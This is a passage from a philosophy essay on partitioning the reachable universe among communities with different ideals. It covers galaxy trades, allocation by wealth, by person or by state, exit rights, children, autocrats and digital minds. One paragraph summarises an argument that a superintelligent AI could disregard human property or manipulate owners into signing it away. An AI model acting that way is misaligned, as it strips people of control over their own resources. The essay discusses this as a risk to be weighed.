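The essay's proposal works best for people who want different places. Another objection concerns people whose ideals condemn each other. One person may see wild nature as a horror full of suffering, while another would find a world managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. The author replies that people who worry about wild animals usually care about the total amount of suffering, so distant galaxies should matter far more to them than Earth does. That is often true, but it doesn't help with Miriam, who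 wants no torture anywhere. Controlling 99% of the universe would not bring her 99% of the way to that. The author admits to having no good answer for such values, but thinks they are rare.

The essay proposes protecting the inner shells with "firewalls" that block information from further out, partly so that ordinary concerns keep their meaning. The inhabitants would not know that people elsewhere live for centuries. The author recognises that this is unfair to them and suggests offering them a new life in a higher level when they die, if they would want it on reflection. But a child born behind the firewall could still spend eighty years in a life she would have left at once if she had known what else there was.

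### Trading galaxies

Market trade is one way to reach such a division. *Stratified Utopia* quotes an example from MacAskill in which most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turn the Milky Way into their utopia, the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, and both groups get nearly the best future they can imagine.

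The utilitarians needn't be numerous. If they are 1% of the population and everyone starts with an equal share, they own 1% of the Milky Way and about 200 million other galaxies. They could trade their part of the Milky Way for the majority's 19.8 billion distant galaxies. Their holdings would grow about a hundredfold, and the majority would gain a billion nearby stars in return for places they never planned to use. Gains of this size explain why Forethought considers trade or compromise, under the right conditions, the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

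The example depends on the majority not wanting the distant galaxies. Suppose instead that Konrad wants as many monks at prayer as matter allows, and his trading partners want as much pleasure as matter allows. Both value systems are linear in resources, so each side, with 10 billion galaxies, achieves half of what it could have achieved with all 20 billion. Each side loses as much by giving up a galaxy as it would gain by receiving one, so neither will accept less than a galaxy in exchange. They can gain from trade only if some galaxies suit one purpose better than the other.

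They could still both gain by making something that serves both purposes. Perhaps there could be monks who enjoy prayer intensely. If a galaxy full of them produced 80% as much prayer as Konrad's ideal galaxy and 80% as much pleasure as his partners' ideal galaxy, both sides should agree to fill all 20 billion galaxies that way. Each would then have 80% of its ideal instead of 50%. If the monks produced only 40% of each ideal, the two sides would do better to keep their territories separate.

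It is an open question whether such overlaps exist, but Forethought gives a reason to expect fewer of them as technology improves. Today, curing diseases is good according to nearly every theory of wellbeing, because healthy people tend to have both more pleasure and more of what they want. But a life designed purely for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy. As people get better at making exactly what is valuable under one theory, they may be willing to give up less of it for something that is also valuable under another.

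Having more groups doesn't solve the problem. If two of a thousand groups with equal shares found a use of matter that was ideal for both, they would still have only 0.2% of the universe together.

Some trades also require people to keep their promises for a very long time. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run computers that produce pleasure, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl might look just like one producing pleasure, so Earl can't easily check that Andy is doing what he agreed to. Even if Earl learned that Andy had cheated, the news would be two million years old, and Earl would have kept his side of the deal all that time.

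A trade in territory is simpler. If Earl and Andy exchange claims before either leaves Earth, Earl never has to know what Andy does with his galaxy. Each only has to stay out of the other's territory, though someone may have to enforce even that. The large gains in MacAskill's example come from this simple kind of trade. People with linear values who want to share the benefits of the same matter would more often need the difficult kind.

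### Who gets the first share

Galaxies must have owners before they can be traded. A bargain between the utilitarians and the majority can leave both better off, but how well each side does depends on what it had at the start. Writers have considered dividing space according to existing wealth, equally among people, and among states.

*If the stars were given out today* calculates how many stars each dollar of existing wealth would buy. The world had about $450 trillion of wealth in 2022, so a dollar would buy 4.4 million stars if all 20 billion galaxies were available. If only the Milky Way were available, each star would cost about $4,500.

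| Net worth | Share of people | Average holding, Milky Way only |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.16 stars |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 3.7 stars |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 30 stars |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 400 stars |

If every reachable galaxy were included, people in the poorest group would average about 3% of a Milky Way each, and the 26 people who had more than $50 billion would average around 5 million Milky Ways. Even 0.16 of a star gives off far more energy than all of humanity uses now, so nobody in the table would be short of heat or food if they could reach what they owned. The inequality may hardly matter to people who only want Runa's valley or Miriam's village.

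The size of a person's share matters for any goal that they can achieve in proportion to their resources. Someone who wants to live as long as possible could probably run a mind about a thousand times longer with a thousand galaxies than with one. Wealth also buys influence over the rules. People who expect present wealth to decide everything have a strong reason to get rich before the division by any means they can, including opposing safety measures that would delay their profits.

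An equal division avoids some of this, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains a version of it. The scenario, which the project presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, describes a world that delays superintelligent AI until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the galaxy auctions into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find the auctions too strange.

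The epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A* gives everyone tickets worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, according to a reader's comment on the Alignment Forum. With 20 billion galaxies, that is two each. People who don't care much about space can sell their tickets, but the reader doubts that many would, or that anyone could afford to pay them. If each person's tickets cost $1 million, the $450 trillion of wealth that existed in 2022 would buy the tickets of only 4.5% of ten billion people. The scenario's economy grows enormously, so buyers would be richer, but so would sellers. By 2035, each person receives an annual dividend of $1.6 million, and few people with that income would need to sell their tickets.

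If people did sell, an equal start could still produce a very unequal result. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group soon gained control of much of the economy. A government could prevent this by banning the sale of shares in space, as many countries do with organs and pension rights.

But a ban on all transfers would also prevent the trades that make *Stratified Utopia* and MacAskill's example attractive. The majority would keep 19.8 billion galaxies they had no plans for, and the utilitarians would be limited to 200 million. A narrower rule could work better. It would let people exchange one region for another after a waiting period, but not sell the last share they needed to live on. Agnes could then trade a distant galaxy for land beside her order, but she couldn't sell her whole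 share during one bad winter.

The same Alignment Forum reader also objected that many of the equal shares would go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, who would waste much of the value their territory could have had. A defender of the scenario replied that its rules forbid slavery and torture, that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than religious war, and that few communities would keep exactly the same dogma for thousands of years. Another participant pointed out that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful. The worry is reasonable on a linear view of value. But if only people with approved beliefs received shares, Konrad and Felix would each want to decide which beliefs were approved.

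States are the third possible owners. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) notes that international law has long described celestial bodies as "the province of all mankind". O'Brien writes in *Beyond UNISPACE* that the Moon Treaty calls for "an equitable sharing by all States Parties" in the benefits of the Moon's resources. Governments disagree about what such principles require. The Space Review reports that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have meanwhile passed their own laws on space mining.

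If every state received an equal share, people's shares would be very unequal. Each of the 193 members of the United Nations would receive about 104 million galaxies. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would have some 10,000 galaxies per person, while India would have about 0.07. Shares in proportion to population would fix that, but each government would still decide who got what inside its own territory, so Agnes would depend on her government's attitude to convents.

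Without an agreed rule, resources may go to whoever reaches them first. *How to make the future better* warns that a single country or company could use a temporary lead in technology to take unowned resources in the solar system and make its advantage permanent. Beyond the solar system, a race would also waste some of the resources. Forethought points out that competitors might burn the resources of whole stars to get their probes to their destinations slightly sooner.

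All of these rules assume that somebody will respect the result. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that a superintelligent AI system probably wouldn't. Property depends on someone powerful enough to enforce it, and the Aztecs' legal claim to their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. A system far stronger than every government could ignore a database of owners, or persuade the owners to sign everything away. If there were many such systems, they might respect one another's property but not humans'. *Dos capital* adds that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns and could end up owning all of it.

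A reply in the comments on *On Owning Galaxies* defends the survival of property as one possibility among many. AI systems might continue to follow their developers' published specifications, obey the law and serve their users. The rich people and officials in charge of them would benefit from keeping money valuable, and a rapid transition would leave little time to replace the existing order. This seems possible, but it requires AI systems to remain obedient as they become far more capable, which is the assumption *On Owning Galaxies* doubts most.

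If the doubters are right about hostile systems, nobody gets a region, whatever rule people agreed on. The essay also argues that a system that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge, and this argument is more useful for choosing a rule. Shares based on existing wealth would then need a better defence than that people already have the money, and equal shares would be a natural starting point.

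Dividing distant galaxies equally would not settle who gets land on Earth, where nearly all of it already has an owner. Most people want things close to home, so the division of Earth may matter more to them than the division of everything else. A person who rents a room in Felix's city might receive two galaxies and still be unable to buy the room. If the landlord wanted to convert the building into a concert hall, the galaxies would help the tenant only if the landlord, or someone else in the city, wanted a galaxy.

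## Leaving a region, and being born into one

A tenant who can't buy her room in Felix's city might decide to live somewhere else. Under Premise 5 she could, because people can find, enter and leave regions. Much of the proposal depends on this premise. When Ines changes her mind about the order, a partition helps her only if she can move, and it helps the victims of a cruel region only if they can get out.

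In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) imagine a woman called Meliha, who lives in a closed community. She decides what to cook and when to clean, while her husband and tradition determine everything else. She is deeply unhappy. Suppose the community is religious. Meliha needs at least five things to leave, and she could lack any one of them while having the other four.

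| What is missing | Meliha's situation |
|---|---|
| Permission | She has savings and a cousin in the city who would take her in, but the elders lock the gate |
| Means | The gate is open, but the city is a week's walk across a desert and she has never had any money |
| Somewhere to go | She could afford the journey, but every region she could reach turns newcomers away |
| Knowledge | A free bus leaves for a welcoming city every morning, but she believes that women live the same way everywhere |
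| The capacity to want to go | She knows about the city and the bus, but can't think of leaving as something a woman like her could do |

Money can provide the means to leave, and a radio might provide the knowledge. A place to go is harder to guarantee, because residents may refuse newcomers. Clara could keep Otto away only because of that power, but if every region uses it against Meliha, her permission to leave is useless. At least one region therefore has to accept anyone who arrives. Some versions of the proposal would also remove knowledge on purpose, through the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* or the forgetting that Yampolskiy recommends.

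The capacity to want to leave is the hardest to supply from outside. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan 2006) describes research by Sawitri Saharso on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. These women had the same legal right to divorce as any other Dutch wife, but their religion forbade it, their parents would have been disgraced if they came home, and they had grown up believing that being a grown woman meant being married. One of them described her culture as "like blood coursing through every vein in my body". Fagan distinguishes her from someone who faces a ban or a threat, because she would have to become a different person to leave. But he admits that her sharp criticism of her upbringing shows it hadn't determined everything she thought.

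### Kukathas and Okin

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks outsiders may demand that a community let its members leave, and very little else. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a sea of mutual toleration containing many islands, most of which needn't be liberal. Communities may not enslave people or hold them by force, but otherwise they make their own rules. Leaving is, in his words, "the individual's only fundamental right".

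Kukathas's main reason is conscience. He thinks people suffer badly when others force them to act against it, and that many people's consciences have no place for personal choice. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who has a family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. The fisherman knows little of the world and has never examined his beliefs. Kukathas suggests that he may have a greater interest in being protected from challenges to those beliefs than in facing them. A second example is Fatima, a village wife and mother who has never wanted to be anything else. Kukathas counts her as free even if she doesn't know that she could leave, because nobody would stop her.

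He also thinks that costs alone don't make people unfree. An employer who raises my wages makes it more expensive for me to resign, but she hasn't wronged me. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports his argument against Nozick that a state promising to make leaving a real option has to decide how easy leaving should be, for example whether it should cost a bus fare or a year's rent. Kukathas expects a state with the power to decide such things to start reshaping the communities it was supposed to leave alone.

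Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, had answered an earlier version of this view in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She agreed that the right to leave must outrank any right of the group, but argued that the people who most need it are often the least able to use it. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger and learn to put other people's wishes first. By 20, a boy who dislikes the rules may have a trade and some money, while his sister has two children and no trade or money. The rules are also worse for her, but to get fair treatment by leaving, she would have to give up nearly everyone she loves.

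Unequal freedom to leave can also make the community worse for those who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. If the elders expect unhappy sons to leave and unhappy daughters to stay, they have a reason to listen to the sons.

Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's premise that conscience matters greatly, but they reach a different conclusion. They argue that Meliha's conscience should count too, and she is living by her husband's. Kukathas replies that the majority's conscience may require them to keep the group together. But if that entitles them to withhold schooling so that girls can't manage outside, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also entitle them to stop people from leaving by force, or to impose their rules on the next island.

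This seems right, though it leaves open how much help Meliha is owed. Leaving always means losing something. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, quotes the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that a culture nobody would lose anything by leaving isn't a culture at all. Even in the best-run partition, Meliha would miss her sister's cooking. Other obstacles exist because somebody created them to keep her in, such as a rule that women may own nothing. Shunning is hard to classify, because her family are free to choose whom they speak to, but if they all refuse to speak to her again, they impose a penalty that few people could bear.

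Kukathas and Okin are partly arguing about different things. He mainly asks when outsiders may interfere, while she asks whether women can really leave. Premise 5 depends on the answer to Okin's question. Even if Kukathas is entirely right that nobody may send inspectors into Meliha's village, Meliha would still not have the life she would endorse.

Ben-Porath proposes helping people after they leave a community instead of changing the community itself. She describes the "lost boys" of a polygamous sect in the western United States, the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints. Some of them left by choice, and the sect's leader expelled others so that there would be fewer young men than young women. Many then struggled with unemployment and drugs, which may well have discouraged their friends from following. Ben-Porath recommends adult education, help with housing and medical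 care, and laws that let older teenagers without guardians sign for themselves. Another theorist, Jeff Spinner-Halev, suggested that the Hutterites, who own everything in common, should set aside a few thousand dollars for each person who leaves. Ben-Porath thinks the wider society should pay, because it gains a member while the Hutterites lose one.

In a partition, that would mean the receiving region paying for Meliha's first years there. This would help Meliha if she lacks money, but it wouldn't help anyone who thinks women live the same way everywhere.

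### What people do when they can leave

The Amish, who reject cars and higher education, let their children see something of the alternative before committing to the church. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie, 2005) describes *rumspringa*, or "running around", a period of a year or more that starts at about 16. During it, the church's rules don't bind young people, and they can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music. They then decide whether to join the church, and 85% or more do, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. There were about 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years.

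This result strongly supports partition, since most children raised in a demanding way of life stay after they have had a chance to look around. But they have little time to do so. Amish children usually finish school at about 14, so a boy who likes the city has to compete there with people who have four more years of education. Girls may see less of the city than boys because their parents supervise them more closely. Econlib (2010) nevertheless argues that Amish women are as free as other American women, since they can legally leave and nobody threatens them with violence. The claim is correct by Kukathas's standard, which uses the same two conditions.

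The differences between Amish groups are more informative than the average. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that under 6% of children leave the most traditional groups, while about half leave the most progressive. The researcher Donald Kraybill attributes this to strict groups living in more secluded places, where the outside world seems distant and frightening, while for children of progressive families leaving is a smaller change. If he is right, strict groups keep some of their children because leaving is hard. Less committed families may also move to looser groups, leaving only the most committed parents in the strict ones. The figures can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

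Children tend to leave a faith more often when its members live among everyone else. Deseret News (2026), which is owned by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, reports a Brigham Young University estimate that 50% of Americans raised as Latter-day Saints still identify with the faith as adults, down from 82% in the 1980s. The university considers this a high rate by American standards.

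Communes have to keep adults who chose to join. The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century and found that 39% of the religious ones still existed after 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. He and Eric Bressler (2003) then counted the sacrifices that 83 of these communes required, such as giving up alcohol, possessions or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of sacrifices made no clear difference.

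Strict demands may have kept out people who weren't serious, or made it harder for members to go back to their old lives. Either way, a partition could change over time in a direction that nobody chose. If 100 religious and 100 secular regions started together and survived at those rates, 45 would be left after 20 years, and 39 of them would be religious. A visitor might conclude that people generally preferred strict religious communities, when many had lived in secular ones that didn't last.

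Kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, lasted much longer than most communes while paying every member the same. The economist Ran Abramitzky linked records from the 1983 and 1995 Israeli censuses to see who left. Members with more education and better-paid skills were the most likely to leave, and people who joined from outside had tended to earn less than others before they came.

A small example shows how this can undermine equal sharing. Ten kibbutz members produce 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 points each, pool everything and take 11 each. Each could earn what they produce in the city, but also values the company of the kibbutz at 5 points. The members who produce 18 and 20 leave, because staying is worth only 16 to them. The equal share drops to 9, so the member who produces 16 leaves too. The share then drops to 8, and the member who produces 14 leaves. Six people remain, with 7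 points each.

Now suppose the kibbutz also has good houses and a swimming pool, worth another 5 points to every member, and members who leave can't take a share. Staying is then worth 21 to begin with, so all ten stay. Abramitzky thinks common property held real kibbutzim together in much this way. A debt crisis in the 1980s wiped out much of that property, and the kibbutzim it hit hardest moved furthest from equal pay. Most kibbutzim now pay members at least partly according to what they earn.

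Many people would endorse a life of equal sharing among people of very different abilities. But those who would gain least from leaving can have that life only while those who would gain most agree to stay, so this case also tests premise 3.

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the most hopeful account of choosing between places in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He argued that people hide from a tax collector which public services they want, since they hope others will pay for them. But if people can choose among many towns with different taxes and services, they reveal what they want by where they live. Someone who cares about schools moves to a town with high taxes and good schools, and someone who prefers beaches moves to a town that spends on beaches.

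Tiebout explicitly assumed that people move without difficulty, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on an income that doesn't tie them to a job. He also assumed that what one town does has no effect on others, and that each town has a best size and tries to attract people when it has fewer people than that. Under these conditions, Meliha would have nearly everything she needs.

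The evidence since then is mixed. Wallace Oates (1969) found that, in 53 New Jersey towns, houses cost more where the schools spent more and less where property taxes were higher, so buyers evidently noticed what towns offered. But higher prices also keep out people who want good schools and can't afford the houses. Truman Bewley (1981) constructed cases in which free choice of town leaves everyone worse off than they could be, or never produces a stable pattern of who lives where. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf (2003) tested the theory on data from 1850 to 1990. If people mainly choose towns for their services, towns should grow more different as moving gets cheaper. Moving became far cheaper over that period, yet American towns and counties grew more alike in their policies and in the kinds of people who lived there.

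People respond to what places offer, but jobs, family and prices often matter more to them. Runa shouldn't assume that cheap travel will produce a wilderness for her, because somebody has to want one enough to found it and keep it.

### Promising to stay

Making people forfeit their share of the swimming pool when they leave is a mild way to keep them. Nozick also allowed a stronger one, which was to let people bind themselves by contract to stay. On his view, if Agnes signs a contract to remain in her order for forty years, the order may hold her to it even if she changes her mind.

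Bader points out that this conflicts with Nozick's own model of utopia. Under Nozick's moral theory, Agnes may not break her contract, and keeping her in the convent doesn't count as coercion, because she agreed to it. But in the model, what she signed doesn't matter. If she would now rather live somewhere else, the order is no longer the best community for her, and the world isn't a utopia unless she leaves.

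Some of what Agnes values can exist only if she can't take back her promise, and the other nuns may have given up careers because they trusted it. But when she wants to leave at 50, she knows things about the order that she didn't know when she signed at 25. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) observes that ordinary law already limits how far people can bind themselves. Bankruptcy releases them from hopeless debts, and divorce from bad marriages. An order could likewise be allowed to charge Agnes what it had spent on training her, but not to hold her or to set a sum she could never pay.

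Agnes's leaving can still do great harm. Suppose her order needs ten nuns to keep its round of prayers and has exactly ten. If she goes, the other nine lose the life they would endorse, whereas forcing her to stay takes that life only from her. Bader notes that anyone who just wanted to satisfy as many people as possible would keep her there. That would be inconsistent with the proposal, which is meant to give each person the life they would endorse. But if she leaves, the other nine can't have that life again until they find another recruit.

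Nozick also considered people who stay put while their region changes. If Felix's city voted to ban music, Felix would lose his region without moving, and Nozick suggested that contracts could entitle people like him to compensation. That would help residents who could negotiate when they arrived, but not those who were born there.

Kukathas gives Odysseus as one example of a man who binds himself. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Baccarini and Perhat draw attention to the crew, whose ears he had stopped. He chose to hear the song himself, but he also decided that the crew would not hear it. Perhaps some of them would have thought the song worth the risk. Parents who shut out the rest of the world make the same kind of decision for their children.

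### Three rules for children

One possible rule is that parents decide. Kukathas accepts this rule because he trusts states even less than he trusts parents. He acknowledges that his society would have no authority to prevent genital cutting or ritual scarring, and that it would leave children "at the mercy of their groups". Under this rule, Runa could raise her daughter without ever mentioning the city, and the daughter would probably never find out what she had missed.

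A second rule lets outsiders guarantee a minimum. Norton, who is sympathetic to Kukathas, thinks a liberal society must at least educate everyone and make sure that people who leave can support themselves. He would also let the state remove a sick child whose parents refuse medical care. Ben-Porath would guarantee a different minimum. Teresa, a member of the polygamous sect, was a mother at 17, apparently by a relative twice her age. Ben-Porath would have the state enforce its ordinary laws on rape and marriage for her, as for anyone else. But Ben-Porath opposes using schools to teach children to question their upbringing, and would concentrate on helping adults.

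Under a third rule, every child gets a real chance to leave. The philosopher Michael Otsuka proposed an archipelago much like Kukathas's, except that even a theocracy would have to teach its children enough to choose freely among societies and do well in another one. In *Non-Domination and Political Liberal Citizenship Education*, Neufeld (2019) proposes teaching all students that they have an enforceable right to leave any association, including a religious one, and how to exercise that right. Alexander's central government would enforce something similar.

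Otsuka concedes that his rule might end some communities, and the Amish illustrate how this could happen. Few outsiders join them, and Amish America's *Study* reports only 154 converts in nearly a century. Whether such a community survives therefore depends on how many children each couple has and what share of them stay.

Suppose a community of 1,000 has no converts, and everyone who stays marries another member. The table shows its size after ten generations at three rates taken from the Amish: roughly those of the strictest groups, the average and the most progressive groups.

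| Share of children who stay | Five children per couple | Two children per couple |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.7 million | 600 |
| 85% | 1.9 million | 200 |
| 50% | 9,300 | 1 |

A community with large families can keep growing even if it gives its children a very good chance to leave. At five children per couple, it shrinks only if fewer than 40% stay. If letting parents decide led to the outcome in the first row, and giving children a real chance to leave led to the outcome in the third, the community would survive under either rule.

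If each couple had two children, every child in every generation would have to stay just to keep the community's numbers level. This matters because premise 4 requires populations to stop growing, or to grow very slowly. A small community that recruits nobody will outgrow its land if it has large families and the children stay, and will disappear if it has small families and the children leave. In a partition that limited population strictly, parents who loved their way of life would therefore have a powerful motive to keep their children from hearing about any other.

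Recruiting adults would remove that motive. Agnes's nuns have no children, and their order survives because women choose it. The other regions could also supply many recruits. If one in a million of 8.3 billion people would endorse an Amish life on reflection, that is 8,300 people, enough for dozens of congregations. But they have to know that the life exists, and the community has to admit them. If a valley closes its borders to protect its customs, it also shuts out people who could have continued those customs.

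Some lives may be available only to people who grew up in them. An adult can learn to fish in Kelantan, but she can't acquire a faith she has never thought to doubt, and neither can a child who has spent a term comparing religions. The third rule would probably end that kind of life, and if the fisherman would endorse having had it, his grandchildren have lost something. This seems a smaller loss than the one the first rule allows. A grandchild who knows about the world can still fish, pray and stay at home, while Runa's daughter can't choose a city that nobody has told her about. The proposal is to give each person a life they would endorse, with no guarantee for communities, so it needs something close to the third rule. Under that rule, parents who think it sinful to let their children hear of other lives will not have the life they would endorse.

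Runa might reasonably ask how much of a chance is enough, since lessons about the city take afternoons away from life in the woods. If a year in the city at 16 counts as a real chance, every city child might be owed a year of woodland life at the same age, and city parents may dislike that as much as Runa dislikes the year in the city.

### A share of space for an autocrat

Children born soon after a region is founded may be able to complain to its founders, but later generations can't. Suppose 1,000 settlers unanimously approve a constitution and their population then doubles every 20 years, as the Amish population does. After 200 years, about a million people would live under a constitution that none of them agreed to.

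One critic of plans like *AI 2040* worried in 2026 that if China received a share of space and could do as it liked there, a dictator might end up with power over as many as 10<sup>52</sup> future people, which is more than 10<sup>42</sup> for every person now alive. A share proportional to China's population would be about 3.4 billion galaxies. To the critic, an agreement that placed all these people under one person's power forever seemed wrong even if their lives were good, as they might be, since a dictator might have no interest in making them miserable.

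People in such a region could lack all five things Meliha needed. The ruler could forbid them to leave, but would hardly need to, because the next region might be two million light years away. Their schools could teach that nobody else had survived. The ruler might also choose what kinds of people came to exist there and make sure they were loyal.

Refusing to share is dangerous as well. If an autocrat has the means to fight for a third of everything, offering less may start the war that the partition was meant to prevent, and the people who died in it would have no say either. Dividing space among individuals instead of governments would help only if governments couldn't take the shares back from their citizens. A better bargain might give the autocrat's followers secure territory on the condition that anyone born there can learn about other regions and leave. The autocrat could agree to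 that and later ignore it. Once ships have left for another galaxy, nobody could find out in time to intervene, so the parties would have to settle how to enforce the condition before anyone set off.

A smaller grant would also reduce the harm without depending on anyone's honesty. Nearly everything a ruler and a billion living supporters could want for themselves would fit in a tiny part of one galaxy. The other 3.4 billion galaxies would matter mainly to people who don't exist yet, and the ruler has no obvious claim to speak for them.

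### Animals, and minds made inside a region

Farm animals can't use Kukathas's right to leave or Otsuka's schooling. If their treatment matters, someone has to directly limit what a region may do to them.

Digital minds might understand the alternatives perfectly and still be unable to leave, because they run on hardware that someone else owns. Copying could make this worse. Suppose a digital mind, Vera, asks to leave a region that mistreats her, and the region sends a copy of her to Felix's city. Both remember asking to leave, but the original is still in the region that mistreats her. Vera has left only if the original doesn't remain behind, and whether stopping the original would rescue Vera or kill her depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

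People who leave a region also need somewhere to live. A region that could make a billion minds in an afternoon might let them all leave, but no city could take them all in. Felix's ten copies had to live on his original share, and a similar rule could require anyone who makes a mind to set aside enough resources for it to live elsewhere. Parents on Earth don't have to do this for their children, but they can't have nearly as many so quickly.

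Makers could avoid the expense by creating only minds that would never want to leave. Nozick's ban on imagining contented slaves would forbid this if it applied to real creation. But a maker has to give a mind some wants, as a parent gives a child a first language, because a mind with none would have no reason to choose one region over another. A maker who gave Vera a liking for quiet, and left her free to discover how much she liked it, would be doing roughly what Runa does when she takes her daughter walking. A maker who made Vera unable to enjoy anything outside the maker's own region would have denied her any real chance to leave.

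## The authority that all regions would have to share

If Vera's makers left her unable to enjoy life anywhere else, they would be unlikely to punish themselves for it, so somebody outside their region would have to stop them. Somebody would also have to stop Konrad's army and open the gate that Meliha's elders locked. Premise 6 is that a common authority can do all of this without denying anyone the life they would endorse.

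At least five tasks are too big for a single region, or give it a reason to cheat.

| Task | Why one region can't do it alone | What the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping invasion | Runa's valley has no army | More force than any likely attacker |
| Settling harms that cross borders | If smoke from Felix's city drifts over the order, each side will judge in its own favour | Measurements and a court |
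| Guaranteeing exit | The people who would have to open the gate are the ones who locked it | Access to residents, transport, and a region that takes everyone |
| Supplying common goods | A shield against asteroids also protects regions that didn't pay for it | Money, or a binding agreement to share the cost |
| Preventing weapons or experiments that could destroy everyone | One careless region is enough | Knowledge of what goes on inside every region |

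Regions could supply some common goods by contract. Suppose an asteroid shield takes 100 points to build and is worth 2 points to each of 100 regions. No region would build it alone, and each would like the others to build it. Nozick considered a similar problem with charity and suggested that people could sign a contract to give on condition that others gave too. If a few refused, he thought the rest should try to ignore them. Here, if three regions refused, the share of each of the other 97 would rise only from 1 point to about 1.03.

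Ignoring three regions is a terrible idea if they are experimenting with something that could kill everyone. Physicists have speculated, for example, that empty space could collapse into a different state, and that the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether people could trigger this. But suppose a million regions each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing an accident this destructive. The chance of getting through a century without one is about 37%, and the chance of getting through five centuries is under 1%. Having many independent regions protects well against a shared moral mistake, because the others may need only one success to copy. However, each additional region adds to the risk of an accident that kills everyone.

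### Three designs

Nozick's minimal state would protect people against violence, theft and fraud, enforce contracts, and do little else. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) calls this state a meta-utopia because it is only the setting in which other communities can exist. Those communities needn't be libertarian. Agnes's order could abolish private property among its members if they had all agreed.

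Nozick argued that such a state could arise without anyone violating anyone's rights. People with no government would pay companies to protect them, one company would come to dominate each territory, and after some further steps it would protect everyone there. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* then offers the argument from utopia as separate support for the same state.

Bader thinks this second argument shows less than Nozick wanted. Any authority that forbids more than the use of force will rule out some community that somebody might like best, so the minimal state is the largest one that could suit everybody's preferences about their own community. This sets only an upper limit on the state and doesn't show that people need one that large, or any state at all.

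The argument from utopia also doesn't settle what counts as an invasion, because it contains no theory of property. Nozick's state would stop one community from seizing another's assets, but when Agnes's order and its rival both claim the holy hill, somebody has to decide who owns it before they can identify the invader. Bader adds that a state that does more than Nozick's might sometimes bring people closer to utopia. It could pay for Clara's move, organise the twenty families who are each waiting for the others to go first, or subsidise new communities when people are too timid to try them.

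*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) concludes that Nozick's argument from rights fails at every step. It attributes much of this failure to his unstated reliance on a restricted conception of natural rights, and holds that an absolute conception would not have let him justify a state.

Kukathas (2012) argues in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* that even a minimal state is too much. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's summary, he thinks its taxes could destroy communities that produce little surplus. Suppose Agnes's order produces 104 points a year and needs 100 to live on. A 5% tax would take 5.2 points, leaving the order short each year and eventually closing it, while a city that produced 300 and needed 200 would still have 85 to spare. A tax on surplus alone would spare the order, but a tax official would then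 have to decide how much the nuns need to live on.

Kukathas also denies that a state can ever be merely a framework, because it offers people a way of life of its own and has the force to defend it. He prefers anarchy. Natural Rights Libertarian replies that Nozick was describing an ideal state, so the record of real ones doesn't refute him, and that places without a state today are violent and chaotic.

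That reply may successfully defend Nozick, but it gives less support to premise 6, which needs an authority that actual people could build and keep within its limits. Kukathas's worry is therefore serious here even if he misread Nozick. His alternative also has a serious problem, because without a shared defence, Runa's valley is safe only until someone strong and intolerant decides to interfere with it.

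The UniGov of *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* has much more to do. In Alexander's story, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group big enough to support a colony. Every community contributes to a joint army, which UniGov uses against invaders and against polluters who refuse to stop. UniGov also lets each community decide how much contact it has with the others, so nobody may import televisions into a community that has given up technology, or broadcast to people who don't want to listen.

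UniGov's strictest rules concern children. A child who wants to leave can go to an embassy and get a free flight to another community, and UniGov will burn down any city that tries to stop her. Since some children may not know that they can leave, every child takes a class from a UniGov representative, who describes the other communities, starting with the capital, which admits everyone, and explains how to reach them. People who benefit from a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes pay a higher tax rate in their new home.

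This would give Meliha permission to leave, a flight, a destination and the knowledge that the destination exists. But the punishment is badly designed, because if UniGov burned down her city after the elders locked the gate, it might kill her sister, who had done nothing wrong.

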